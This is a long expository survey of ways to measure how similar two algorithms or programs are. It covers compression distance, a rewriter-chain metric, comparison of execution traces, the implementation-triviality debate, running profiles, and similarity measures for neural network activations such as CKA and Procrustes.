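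Li and colleagues used this formula to build a family tree of 20 mammals from their mitochondrial DNA, and another of 52 languages from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Both trees largely matched specialists' views. In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi developed the method into a general tool for grouping files. An earlier application was detecting plagiarism in student programs, which suits the method because a copied program usually keeps long passages of the original. Long names also affect this distance less than they affect edit distance, because a compressor can refer back to a name after its first appearance.

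But compressors find only simple regularities. Li and colleagues point out that a program of perhaps 10,000 bits can compute the first 10²³ binary digits of π, while no standard compressor can shorten those digits significantly. Table is a smaller example. It is long even after compression, and a compressor won't detect that Subtract generates its entries, so the compression distance between the two programs is close to 1. This agrees with ordinary judgement only because the compressor misses the connection.

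The choice of compressor also matters. *Information Distance: New Developments* (2012) reports that the common compressor gzip puts mitochondrial genomes at distances between 0.5 and 1 from themselves, because it can't detect repetition that far back. Another compressor, PPMZ, gives at most 0.006. Compression distance is a better way to compare the texts of programs, but it still reveals little about their methods.

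### Constants larger than the programs

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language in which the shortest program is written. Changing the language changes it by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that interprets one language in the other. This constant hardly matters for a book or a genome, but it can matter for the programs in algorithm textbooks because they are short.

Some of these constants are known for binary lambda calculus, a minimal language that John Tromp designed partly to keep them small. According to *Binary Lambda Calculus*, a 167-bit program in this language generates an endless sequence marking which numbers are prime. But the constant in a basic inequality about describing two texts together is 657 bits, nearly four times as much. Interpreter sizes vary even more. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) lists a 210-bit interpreter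 for lambda calculus, a 1,269-bit interpreter for another tiny language, and a universal Turing machine by Roger Penrose that takes 5,495 bits.

*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov as expecting reasonable languages to give complexities that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Hundreds of bits are still enough to hide the difference between two short programs. *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any given sequence there is a machine that makes its complexity minimal. Someone could likewise design a language with a single instruction for replacing Subtract by Remainder, which would make those two programs almost as close as Subtract and Typo. The theory allows such a language and guarantees only that the advantage is bounded.

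Long programs have a different problem, which is that much of their length can be padding, such as useless code or comments. If we add a comment of a million random bits to Subtract, the result is about a million bits from the original, and the normalised distance between them is close to 1. If we add the same comment to Remainder, the normalised distance between the two padded programs is close to 0, because the comment makes up nearly all of both. We can't solve this by first replacing each program with the shortest one that computes the same function, since Subtract and Remainder would then become the same program.

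### Doubrovinski's chains of rewriters

Doubrovinski's preprint *When are two algorithms the same?*, which shares its title with the paper by Blass and colleagues, tries to avoid these problems by restricting the translations. It compares only programs that compute the same function. A rewriter, which Doubrovinski calls an interpreter, always halts and turns the text of any program into the text of a program that computes the same function. It must do this for every program, not just the two being compared.

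The distance between programs i and j is the smallest number k for which some chain of rewriters, each of complexity at most k, turns i into j. In symbols, d(i, j) is the smallest possible value of

max(K(s₁), K(s₂), …, K(sₙ))

over all chains of rewriters with sₙ(… s₂(s₁(i)) …) = j. Only the most complex rewriter counts, so using more steps is free.

A program that strips comments is a rewriter, and so is one that renames a variable after checking that the new name isn't already in use. We can turn Subtract into Renamed using rewriters that each add one particular letter to a variable's name, or leave the program unchanged if the new name would clash with something. A few dozen of these simple rewriters are enough to build names of any length. Similar rewriters can add random comments letter by letter just as easily. All the padded versions of a program therefore lie within one fixed distance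 of it.

But if small steps are free, it may seem that they could turn any program into any other that computes the same function. Doubrovinski answers this with an imaginary language in which every program begins with 1 or 2 and contains a separator, S. A program of the form

1 A S B

runs A and treats B as a comment, while 2 A S B runs B instead. Let A be mergesort and B quicksort. Starting from mergesort alone, simple rewriters can add quicksort after the separator, letter by letter. If another simple rewriter could change the 1 to a 2, we could then delete mergesort. This would be another version of the append-then-delete chain for proofs.

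But changing the 1 to a 2 isn't a valid rewriter. It preserves the behaviour of this program, but it would break a program in which A sorts a list and B adds up its entries. A rewriter can't check in general whether A and B compute the same function, by Rice's theorem. It could limit the change to programs where A and B are exactly these two texts, but then it would have to contain a description of both and would no longer be simple.

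### What he proves about the metric

Doubrovinski proves that the distance has no upper bound. Suppose every program for the greatest common divisor were within distance k of Subtract. Fewer than 2 to the power k + 1 programs have at most k bits, so a finite set of rewriters would connect all the programs for the greatest common divisor. We could then list all of these programs, and no others, by applying the rewriters to Subtract in every possible order.

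We could use such a list to solve the halting problem. For any program A and input i, we can build a program, as in the earlier discussion of Rice's theorem, that computes the greatest common divisor exactly when A never halts on i. We could then run A on i while checking the list for this program. Eventually either A would halt or the program would appear on the list, and we would know whether A halts on i.

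The metric axioms hold up to an additive constant. Symmetry is the hardest to prove, because many rewriters lose information. A rewriter that strips comments turns many programs into Subtract, so we can't just run it backwards. Doubrovinski instead searches for programs that the rewriter turns into Subtract and notes the step at which the one we want turns up, say step 5,000. Simple rewriters write 5,000 into a comment, and a final rewriter repeats the search up to that step and outputs the program it finds. The translation back is therefore longer by only a constant.

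Another theorem shows that replacing a subroutine moves the whole program by no more than the distance between the old and new subroutines, plus a constant. Unlike context distance, this distance doesn't grow when the program calls the subroutine many times. The metric also avoids a conflict in the yes-or-no relation that Doubrovinski first considered, which counts two programs as the same if a chain of rewriters, each simpler than both programs, links them. Suppose two large programs are identical except that one calls Subtract and the other calls Remainder. A rewriter might be complex compared with Subtract but simple compared with the large programs. The relation could then count the large programs as the same but their subroutines as different.

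The metric is extremely hard to estimate. A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program halts on a given input, would let us compute the information distance exactly. But Doubrovinski proves that no procedure using this device can even roughly estimate his metric for all pairs of programs like Subtract, which compute functions with infinitely many inputs. This holds even if, for example, we accept any estimate between the base-2 logarithm of the true distance and 2 to the power of that distance. For a true distance of 10, any estimate from 3.4 to 1,024 would be acceptable.

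For each program e, the proof constructs a program that is close to a fixed one if e halts on every input, and very far from it otherwise. Even a crude estimate of the distance would then reveal whether e always halts. A halting oracle can determine whether e halts on any one input, but not whether it halts on every input. Checking whether something is a valid rewriter is hard for the same reason.

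These results come from a preprint, so they deserve some caution. Doubrovinski states that Claude, an AI model, helped propose and draft several of the proofs, including those about subroutines and the halting oracle, and that he verified them all. He leaves open whether his metric is the only natural one. He would like to show that it is the smallest distance satisfying a few simple assumptions, just as Kolmogorov complexity is the smallest measure of its kind up to a constant, but he hasn't succeeded.

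### Tests on familiar programs

The tests below follow from Doubrovinski's definition, though they aren't his. The metric gives no distance between Subtract and either Table or Typo, because no rewriter may change the function a program computes. For the same reason, the metric can't compare a trained network that makes occasional mistakes with the algorithm it approximates.

If we included Table by requiring rewriters to preserve behaviour only on pairs of numbers up to 1,000, a simple rewriter could replace any program that is correct on those pairs with any other such program. It would read the second program and a time limit from a comment, run both programs on all million pairs, and replace the first with the second only if both finished in time with the same answers. Since simple rewriters can write the comment letter by letter, Table, Remainder and every other program that is correct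 on those pairs would lie within one fixed distance of Subtract.

On the original definition, short programs can't be far apart either. A rewriter that replaces program i with program j and leaves every other program alone has complexity at most K(i) + K(j), plus a small term. A compact quicksort and a compact mergesort might have 300 characters each, or 4,800 bits in total at 8 bits per character. This is less than the length of Penrose's universal machine, so the choice of language could matter as much as the difference between the algorithms. Doubrovinski proves that if only one rewriter is allowed, infinitely many pairs come close to the upper limit of K(i) + K(j). It is an open question whether this also happens with chains.

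A stronger objection applies to programs of any length. Mathematicians can prove in a formal system that quicksort and mergesort always give the same output, and a computer can check the proof. Simple rewriters can add quicksort and this proof to mergesort as a comment. Another rewriter then checks the proof, outputs quicksort if the proof is valid, and otherwise leaves the program unchanged. This rewriter always halts, and it preserves every program's behaviour as long as the formal system proves only true equivalences. Its complexity depends on the proof checker, not on the two programs. All pairs of programs that the system can prove equivalent therefore lie within one fixed distance of each other.

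The trick of adding a second program and switching to it therefore works if we also add a proof. The theorem that distances are unbounded still holds, but the very distant pairs are ones whose equivalence the system can't prove. Doubrovinski writes that structural differences between algorithms require complex transformations, but for textbook algorithms the required complexity is at most about that of a proof checker. The metric may still put Renamed nearer to Subtract than Remainder is, since renaming probably takes a simpler rewriter. But all such differences in distance are below one fixed limit, and at that scale changing the language could reverse them.

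The free steps cause trouble with the median-of-k quicksort chain too. Joining two chains never requires a more complex rewriter than the chains already contain, so

d(i, k) ≤ max(d(i, j), d(j, k)).

This condition is stronger than the triangle inequality, and a metric that meets it is called an ultrametric. In the quicksort chain, one rewriter can recognise this particular program and raise the number of elements the program samples by two. Applying it 50 times produces no greater distance than applying it once. Ordinary quicksort is therefore no further from the version that first sorts the whole list than the most distant neighbours in the chain are from each other. Under an ordinary metric, the small steps could add up to a larger distance. Doubrovinski regards the hierarchy of clusters that an ultrametric produces as an advantage. For any chosen distance limit, though, these clusters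 behave much like the groups that Blass and colleagues argued against, because a chain of small changes can't leave its cluster unless one of the steps exceeds the limit.

### Why the idea fails for proofs

Doubrovinski was originally interested in proofs. The mathematician David Hilbert considered including the question of when two proofs are essentially the same in his list of problems. But applying Doubrovinski's construction directly to proofs puts all proofs of a given theorem within a fixed distance of each other, however different their ideas are. This is because a computer can check any formal proof, so it can list all the proofs of the theorem by searching through every possible text. A simple rewriter can then read a number from a comment and output the proof at that place in the list, whatever proof it started from.

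Doubrovinski suggests permitting only transformations that can be defined in a type theory (a kind of formal system) that can't express an unlimited search. This would exclude the rewriter that causes the collapse. He leaves the details to future work.

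## Comparing the steps of execution

Outputs don't reveal a program's method, and much of its text has nothing to do with the method. A program's trace, its sequence of states on one input, seems a better place to look. On the input (12, 30), Subtract and Remainder have these traces:

| Round | Subtract | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| start | (12, 30) | (12, 30) |
| 1 | (12, 18) | (30, 12) |
| 2 | (12, 6) | (12, 6) |
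| 3 | (6, 6) | (6, 0) |

Both programs then output 6. If we match the states by position, half of them are identical, but this is mostly luck. Remainder's first round only swaps the numbers, because 12 divided by 30 leaves a remainder of 12, and this extra round happens to align the two traces. If we start from (30, 12) instead, Subtract passes through (30, 12), (18, 12), (6, 12) and (6, 6), while Remainder passes through (30, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so only the starting states match.

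Someone who understands both programs would match them differently. One division replaces several subtractions, so Remainder's (12, 6) corresponds to Subtract's (6, 12), and Subtract's intermediate state (18, 12) has no counterpart. To match the traces this way, we have to ignore the order of the numbers and skip some of Subtract's states. For the input (1000, 1), we have to skip nearly all of them.

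Compiler engineers have a similar problem. A compiler translates source code into machine code and often rearranges it for speed. To check that the machine code still does the same thing, engineers need to know which points in the two versions correspond. *Counterexample-Guided Correlation Algorithm for Translation Validation* (Gupta, Rose and Bansal) describes finding these points automatically as a difficult subproblem, even though one version is a translation of the other.

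### Bisimulation

In computer science, the standard condition for a good matching between the states of two programs is that it is a bisimulation, meaning that matched states look the same to an observer and always lead to states that also match. Two programs are bisimilar if some bisimulation matches their starting states on every input.

Whether two programs are bisimilar depends on what the observer can see. If she sees both numbers after every round, Subtract and Renamed are bisimilar, but Subtract and Remainder aren't, because Subtract turns (12, 30) into (12, 18) and Remainder turns it into (30, 12). If she sees only when a program stops and what it outputs, she can't tell Subtract from Remainder on (12, 30), but she can on (30, 12), where Remainder stops a round earlier. For this second observer, Subtract and Remainder are bisimilar under a looser definition that ignores the number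 of rounds.

Typo never outputs anything, so it isn't bisimilar to Subtract under any of these definitions. A chess program isn't bisimilar to Subtract either, and bisimulation can't express that Typo is much closer. *Logical Correlation* sets bisimulation aside because the paper's goal is a spectrum of similarity, and bisimilarity can at best identify some programs that are certainly very similar.

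### A formula for differences between traces

*Logical Correlation* compares the outputs of two programs first and then works backwards through their traces. For programs p and q that both halt, the distance is

D(p, q) = d(output of p, output of q) + 1 − exp(−S),

where

S = γ d(p₁, q₁) + γ² d(p₂, q₂) + γ³ d(p₃, q₃) + …

Here p₁ is the last state of p before its output, p₂ is the state before that, and so on. The sum stops when the shorter trace ends. The metric d gives the distance between two states as a whole number, and the discount factor γ gives earlier states less weight if it is below 1. A lower value of D means a higher logical correlation.

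For example, let d count the entries in which two states differ, and let γ be 1/2. On (12, 30), the states of Subtract and Remainder, taken in reverse order, differ in 1, 0, 2 and 0 entries. S is then 1/2 + 2/8 = 0.75, and the distance is 1 − exp(−0.75), or about 0.53. On (30, 12), the distance is about 0.68. Table's only state before its output is the input itself. This differs from Subtract's last state in both entries, so the distance between Table and Subtract is about 0.63 on both inputs. On (30, 12), Table is therefore nearer to Subtract than Remainder is, because Table's trace is too short to contain more differences.

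The post suggests adding a penalty for traces of different lengths. This makes Remainder closer to Subtract than Table is on (30, 12) again, but on (1000, 1) it adds more than a thousand to the distance between Subtract and Remainder. A program that follows Subtract exactly and then outputs an answer that is too large by 1 would be far closer to Subtract than Remainder is.

The penalty does fix another problem, a possible failure of the triangle inequality. The post calls its distance a pseudometric, which requires this inequality, but proves only that the distance is symmetric, never negative, and zero between a program and itself. Suppose programs A, B and C all output 5. Before that, A passes through the states 5, 7, 5 and B through 5, 9, 5, while C has only the state 5. Without the penalty, A and B are both at distance 0 from C, because the comparison stops after one state, but they are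 not at distance 0 from each other.

### Where the formula fails

The part of the formula that compares traces is always below 1, while different outputs are at least 1 apart. So without the length penalty, programs with the same output are always nearer to each other than to any program with a different output. *Logical Correlation* gives an example where this seems wrong. One program computes a string of bits, a second computes the same string in a completely different way, and a third runs the first and then flips every bit. If the first program is an agent's decision procedure, the agent seems to have far more control over the third program's output than over the second's, but the formula puts the second nearer to the first. *Logical Correlation* accepts this for now.

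A commenter asked why logical correlation should be a metric, since statistical correlation can be positive, negative or neutral. A distance can't represent negative correlation separately. If a program always does the opposite of what an agent does, a large distance between them shows only that they are very different, even though the agent can predict the program's choice perfectly from her own.

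The formula also fails on mirror-image machines. Suppose we swap the left and right moves in a Turing machine. The new machine does the same work on a reversed tape, but the formula treats the two machines as very different.

The author also objects that the formula compares states without accounting for which states influence which. A program that played back a stored recording of Subtract's states on (12, 30) and then output 6 would be at distance 0 from Subtract on that input, even though it did no subtraction.

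### Measuring each cell's influence

The post's attempted repair compares each tape cell's influence on the output instead of the states themselves. We pick one bit of each program's output and, at each step, measure how much each cell affects that bit, which we can test by flipping the cell and letting the program continue. The effect may depend on which other cells we flip, so the post uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among players. A cell's Shapley value is the average change that flipping it makes to the output bit, over all the orders in which we could flip the cells one by one.

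Suppose the output will be 1 if at least one of two cells contains a 1, and both now contain 0. Flipping either cell first changes the output, and flipping the other then changes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. A cell that the program never reads has a Shapley value of 0.

But suppose the output is 1 only if exactly one of the cells contains a 1. Flipping a cell first changes the output from 0 to 1, and flipping it second changes the output back to 0, so its average effect is 0. Together these cells determine the output completely, but they get the same value as cells that the program ignores. The calculation is also slow, because 30 cells have over a billion combinations of flips, and each requires running the program to the end.

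To keep mirror images from being far apart, the repaired formula applies a single rearrangement of one tape's cells to the whole run, chosen to make the two sets of influences as similar as possible. The author thinks this is too permissive, because it also matches programs that seem quite different. One could penalise rearrangements that take many swaps, but reversing a tape of 100 cells takes 50 swaps, so mirror images would again be far apart.

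Rearranging cells doesn't help with differences in timing. If one program computes the left half of its output first and another computes the right half first, the formula still puts them far apart, even if they compute each half in a similar way. The author doesn't know how to fix this without "even more ugly hacks".

*Logical Correlation* also mentions the alternative of running both programs on random starting tapes and measuring the mutual information between their traces, which is how much one trace reveals about the other. The author likes this idea but notes that it needs many samples. It has a more basic problem if both programs start from the same tape and each trace includes it, because anyone with one trace can then run the other program on the same input to get the other trace. The mutual information is therefore the same for every pair of deterministic programs, so a useful test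 also has to limit the computation allowed for getting from one trace to the other.

### Cheap translations between traces

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a test of this kind, which she had only just thought of, in a comment on LukasM's post. Under her test, two programs that compute the same function are equivalent if a simple procedure with access to one program's trace can produce any requested part of the other's, and vice versa. The procedure must take much less computation than running the programs from the beginning.

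This test handles the cases where the formula fails. A simple procedure can read a tape backwards, or find the right half of an output before the left. The procedure can also flip every bit if we drop the condition that the programs compute the same function.

It is less clear how the test applies to Subtract and Remainder. Suppose we have Remainder's trace on (1000, 1) and want Subtract's state after 500 rounds. We can calculate 1000 − 500 × 1 = 500, which gives (500, 1) with far less work than 500 subtractions. But this calculation uses only the input, so Table's trace would have been just as helpful. A procedure can sometimes work out a slow program's states without using the other trace.

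In the other direction, Remainder needs only one division on (1000, 1), so no procedure can take much less computation than running it. LukasM replied to Kosoy that computational complexity "behaves kind of weirdly at low complexities", and this may be an example. Kosoy then suggested that the procedure's memory should grow only with the logarithm of the length of what it reads. That is enough to scan Subtract's trace for the points where the smaller number becomes the larger, which correspond to Remainder's states. It is probably too little to run Euclid's method from the input alone, since nobody has found a way to compute greatest common divisors with so little memory.

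### A counter that runs Subtract

If we drop the limits on the procedure, comparing traces becomes trivial. Consider a counter that passes through the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 and does nothing else. We can map these to Subtract's states on (12, 30):

- 0 stands for (12, 30);
- 1 stands for (12, 18);
- 2 stands for (12, 6);
- 3 stands for (6, 6).

This map matches each step of the counter to a correct step of Subtract. If a system runs an algorithm whenever such a map exists, then the counter runs Subtract, and so does anything else that passes through four different states. A distance that allowed every such map would be 0 between any two traces of four different states.

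Philosophers have discussed this problem mainly in connection with minds. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, runs every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument. Putnam considers a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Putnam labels all its states from the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and the rest B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, the same sequence as the automaton.

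*Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) describes John Searle's less formal version, in which a brick wall contains so much microscopic activity that some pattern in it must match a computer running Microsoft Word. In LukasM's post, an imaginary opponent points to a waterfall and claims it is running a conscious human mind. LukasM thinks this is absurd but offers no rebuttal, and says any good theory of algorithmic similarity has to deal with such arguments. A later section describes a similar difficulty for trained networks.

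### Requiring the map to cover other inputs

Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock reproduces only one trace of the automaton. To run an algorithm, a system must also behave correctly in situations that don't come up. If it were in any state that stands for A, it would have to move to one that stands for B, even if a passing truck had shaken it. The counter fails this test because it goes through the same four states whatever the input, while Subtract on (21, 6) requires five states.

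But Chalmers shows that a system can easily meet this requirement. It needs a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose we attach a dial to a counter that can count as high as we like, and set the dial to the input. We then map the state "dial at (21, 6), counter at 2" to (9, 6), the pair that Subtract reaches from (21, 6) after two rounds. We map every count after Subtract would have stopped to its final state. This map is correct for every input, even though the system only counts.

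We can also require the system to produce the right outputs. The counter and dial then fail, but Table passes on pairs up to 1,000 if it records its input and counts rounds before answering. Chalmers gives a similar example with a machine that always outputs 0. With a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as running a program that tests whether numbers are prime and outputs 0 either way. He finds this "quite counterintuitive".

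Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a limited period every open system reproduces the trace of one particular run. This claim is weaker than Putnam's, and Chalmers's requirement doesn't refute it, since that requirement concerns what would happen in other runs. The requirement is reasonable for comparing programs, which have to work on many inputs, but it can't help someone who has only a single trace from each program.

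### Requiring the map to respect parts

Chalmers's own solution is to divide states into parts. A state of Subtract consists of x and y, so a system that runs Subtract must have one physical region for x and a separate one for y. If we set the first region to 12 and the second to 5, the next state must be (7, 5). The counter and dial have no such regions, because both x and y depend on the dial and the counter together.

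Very large systems can still meet this condition without doing any arithmetic. Suppose each part records everything that all the parts contained before. Any one part then determines the whole history, so the map can give it whatever value the algorithm requires. With three parts, the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could run a complex computation in this way. But Subtract has two parts and takes three rounds on (12, 30), so its records would grow only eightfold. Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each kind of step, but he leaves the details open. Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account doesn't block the triviality arguments.

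The condition can also be too strict. Many computers use virtual memory, which can move a value to a different physical location while a program runs. Chalmers admits that this is a problem for his account, and that removing the condition on regions altogether would bring the old problem back. Remainder also moves values. On (30, 12), it moves the number 12 from y to x after one round, while Subtract keeps it in y for two rounds. No fixed pairing of the variables matches the two traces, although both programs do the same division.

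### Requiring the map to be simple

Chalmers doesn't pursue the objection that Putnam's groups of states are unnatural, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) proposes judging rival maps by their Kolmogorov complexity, while still requiring them to cover what would have happened on other inputs. This makes running an algorithm a matter of degree, which suits a distance measure and removes the need for a sharp cutoff. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on LukasM's post that he had once imagined turning a person into a rock through a series of tiny steps and found no good place to draw a line.

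The map for the counter and dial isn't very complex. Its instructions are to run Subtract from the dial's setting for as many rounds as the counter shows, which takes little more text to write than Subtract itself. Millhouse's criterion in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018) compares the complexity of the map with that of the machine, so putting the whole program in the map gains nothing. But for a program as short as Subtract, which of two maps counts as simpler can still depend on the language they are written in.

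Kosoy's limit on how much computation the translation may use is a more direct answer, because using this map takes as much arithmetic as running Subtract. She applies the same idea to the waterfall, arguing that no short procedure that uses little computation can decode a human being from it. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, also argues that such thought experiments fail because of computational complexity. This reply is convincing when the computation being decoded is a mind, but less convincing when it is three subtractions, which take almost no computation to repeat.

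LukasM worried that the answer might depend on how we describe the waterfall mathematically, since a contrived description could already contain most of the decoding. We would then need a theory of which descriptions are natural. Kosoy replied that raw sense data is the most natural description, and that the remaining choices in how to describe it make very little difference. Programs have no obvious equivalent of sense data. We can describe a state of Subtract by two numbers, by the bits that store them or by the voltages in a chip, and what counts as a simple map may depend on the description we choose.

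### Comparing running profiles

Another approach avoids matching states altogether by comparing overall measurements of how programs run. Sohail and Ali call their version EMOC, after its four components:

- evaluation, which is 0 if two programs give the same outputs on the chosen inputs and 1 if they disagree;
- memory, which measures how memory use grows from one input size to the next;
- operations, which counts basic operations such as additions and multiplications, regardless of their order;
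- complexity, which measures how running time grows.

For memory and running time, EMOC divides the measurement at each input size by the measurement at the previous size, so ten sizes give nine ratios. For example, bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, and its running time increases by a factor of about 4 when the input grows from 1,000 to 2,000 items. For mergesort, the ratio is about 2.2.

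Sohail and Ali collected 350 Python implementations of algorithms for three problems: sorting a list, searching a list and testing whether a number is prime. They then used a standard clustering method to divide the sorting programs into as many groups as there were algorithms. The method was not given the programmers' labels for which algorithm each program used, but its groups matched those labels with 79.1% accuracy. This is encouraging for such simple measurements, though about one sorting program in five ended up in the wrong group.

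EMOC should easily distinguish Subtract from Remainder. The two programs use different operations, and on inputs of the form (n, 1), doubling n roughly doubles Subtract's running time but hardly affects Remainder's.

But a profile leaves out what the states are and how one leads to another. Bubble sort and the version of insertion sort that swaps neighbours need hardly any extra memory, take quadratic time on average and make exactly the same number of swaps on any list. Their profiles are therefore very similar, even though bubble sort passes through the whole list repeatedly and insertion sort puts one item at a time into its place.

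Useless work can have the opposite effect and make one method look like two. Sohail and Ali describe a program that checks whether a² + b² = c². If it also adds up the factorials of a and b but never uses the sum, its running time, memory use and operations all change. They recommend removing such code before comparing programs.

EMOC can also measure how varied a language model's programs are. With more random output, GPT-4o used more kinds of operation in its sorting programs, but it still didn't produce many different types of algorithm. So a greater variety of operations isn't good evidence of a greater variety of algorithms.

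The evaluation component is especially crude because it gives the same value to a program that is wrong on one of the chosen inputs as to a program that is wrong on all of them. This makes the component a poor fit for trained networks. Sohail and Ali note that a finer scale would require someone to set a tolerance for each problem.

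## Comparing the activations of two networks

The closest thing a trained network has to a trace is its activations, the numbers that its units take on a given input. Suppose we feed the same 1,000 images into two networks and record one layer of each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Each row belongs to the same image in both tables, but the columns don't correspond, because unit 5 in one network has no particular connection to unit 5 in the other. One table may also have more columns. Most measures first centre the tables by subtracting each column's average from its entries.

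### Which changes to ignore

Any useful measure has to ignore the order of the columns, since reordering a layer's units doesn't change what a network computes. Most measures ignore more than this. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) sorts them by how flexible a mapping they allow between the tables. The strictest only match single units with single units. Others allow any rotation, which mixes the columns but preserves the distance between every two rows. Rotations here include reflections, so reordering the columns counts as one. The loosest allow any linear recombination of the columns, which can also stretch the table in some directions and shrink it in others.

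Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prefer to ignore rotations and overall scale, but not stretches. A good argument for ignoring stretches too is that the next layer can undo them with different weights, leaving the network's output the same. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to stretching, and that networks trained from different random weights tend to share their largest directions of variation. They also prove that a measure that ignores every reversible linear recombination gives the same score to all layers with at least as many independent units as there are inputs. With 1,000 images, any two layers of 1,000 independent units would seem identical, whatever the networks had learned. They still call the measurement of similarity "an ill-defined problem", because it isn't clear which aspects of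 the activations should count.

### Three formulas

In the formulas below, XᵀY is the grid of dot products between the columns of X and the columns of Y, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

Canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. If the narrower table has p columns, this gives p correlations, and a common summary is their mean square:

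(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / p.

This measure ignores all reversible linear recombinations.

The Procrustes distance is what remains after we rotate one table to fit the other as closely as possible. It is the smallest value of

‖XR − Y‖

over all rotations R, with columns of zeros added to the narrower table if necessary. To ignore overall scale, we can first rescale both tables so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1.

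Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, is

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations and overall scale. We can also calculate it without comparing columns. For each network, we make a grid of the dot products between every two rows, which shows how similar the network's activations are for each pair of images. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two grids, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a related method from neuroscience, correlates the networks' distances between pairs of inputs.

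The Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, because rotating X to fit Y and then Y to fit Z is one way of rotating X to fit Z. It is 0 between a table and its rotated copy, so it is a pseudometric on tables rather than a metric. CKA is a similarity, and 1 − CKA is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality. If the grids of three networks lie at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°, 1 − CKA is 0.13 between neighbours but 0.5 between the outer two, which is more than 0.13 + 0.13. The angle between grids obeys the triangle inequality. So does the angle whose cosine is the mean squared canonical correlation, as long as the tables compared have the same number of independent columns.

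### Deleting the answer

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features, already centred. Feature a has squared length 100 and records how bright an image is. Feature b has squared length 1 and is the only one that records whether the image shows a cat, which is what the network has to report. If we delete b, the only dot product left between the two tables is that of a with itself, so linear CKA is

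100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995.

The measure gives almost a perfect score to a layer that has lost the answer. The table below compares this with two other changes.

| Change to the layer | Mean squared canonical correlation | Procrustes distance, after rescaling | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete b | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99995 |
| replace b with an unrelated feature of the same size | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.9999 |
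| shrink a to the size of b | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Shrinking *a* loses no information, since the next layer could undo it by multiplying by 10. Yet it is by far the largest change according to both CKA and Procrustes. Canonical correlation is correctly unaffected by the shrinking, but it also fails to detect the deletion of *b*, because the only column left in the narrower table appears unchanged in the wider one.

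CKA is so insensitive to b because it squares the strength of each shared direction. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that Procrustes adds up these strengths without squaring them, so small features count for more. The paper also shows that linear regression can sometimes predict one table perfectly from another even when their CKA is close to 0. Conversely, a CKA near 1 guarantees good predictions only on average. After deleting b, we can still predict 99% of the original layer's total variation, but all of that 99% is brightness.

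### How well the measures do on tests

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test for similarity measures. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random weights, then used each measure to match each layer in one copy with the most similar layer in another. The matching layer should be the one in the same position. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and only 10.6% and 1.4% with two versions of canonical correlation. Guessing would be correct about 10% of the time. The measures differed much less on transformers, where all of them did reasonably well.

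In another experiment, they made a network eight times deeper, and more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one as measured by CKA. They checked this by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the network, so the later layers seemed to add little. This is better evidence for CKA than the matching test, which a measure can pass just by distinguishing early layers from late ones. A measure could do that using large features alone, without detecting a small one like b.

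CKA can also change a lot when a single input moves. Take a layer with ten uncorrelated features, each with variance 1 over 1,000 images, where one image lies exactly at the average. If we move this image 100 units away, about 30 times the typical distance from the centre, CKA between the old and new layers is about 0.28. Moving an image can also raise the score. Two unrelated layers of this kind have a CKA near 0, but it rises to about 0.77 if both place the same image 100 units out. Someone could therefore get a high score without making the layers treat the other 999 images any more alike.

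Transformers produce some very large activations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) cut these off before comparing models.

### Whether large models converge

Huh and colleagues claim that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. They compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. To compare vision models with language models, they gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, so that matching rows in the two tables of activations came from an image and its caption.

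Huh and colleagues measured the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each image, they found the ten other images with the most similar activations in the vision model. They did the same for its caption in the language model and counted how many of the ten matched. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. They had first tried CKA, but it showed only "a very weak trend". They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, because it also depends on how similar a model's activations are for unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

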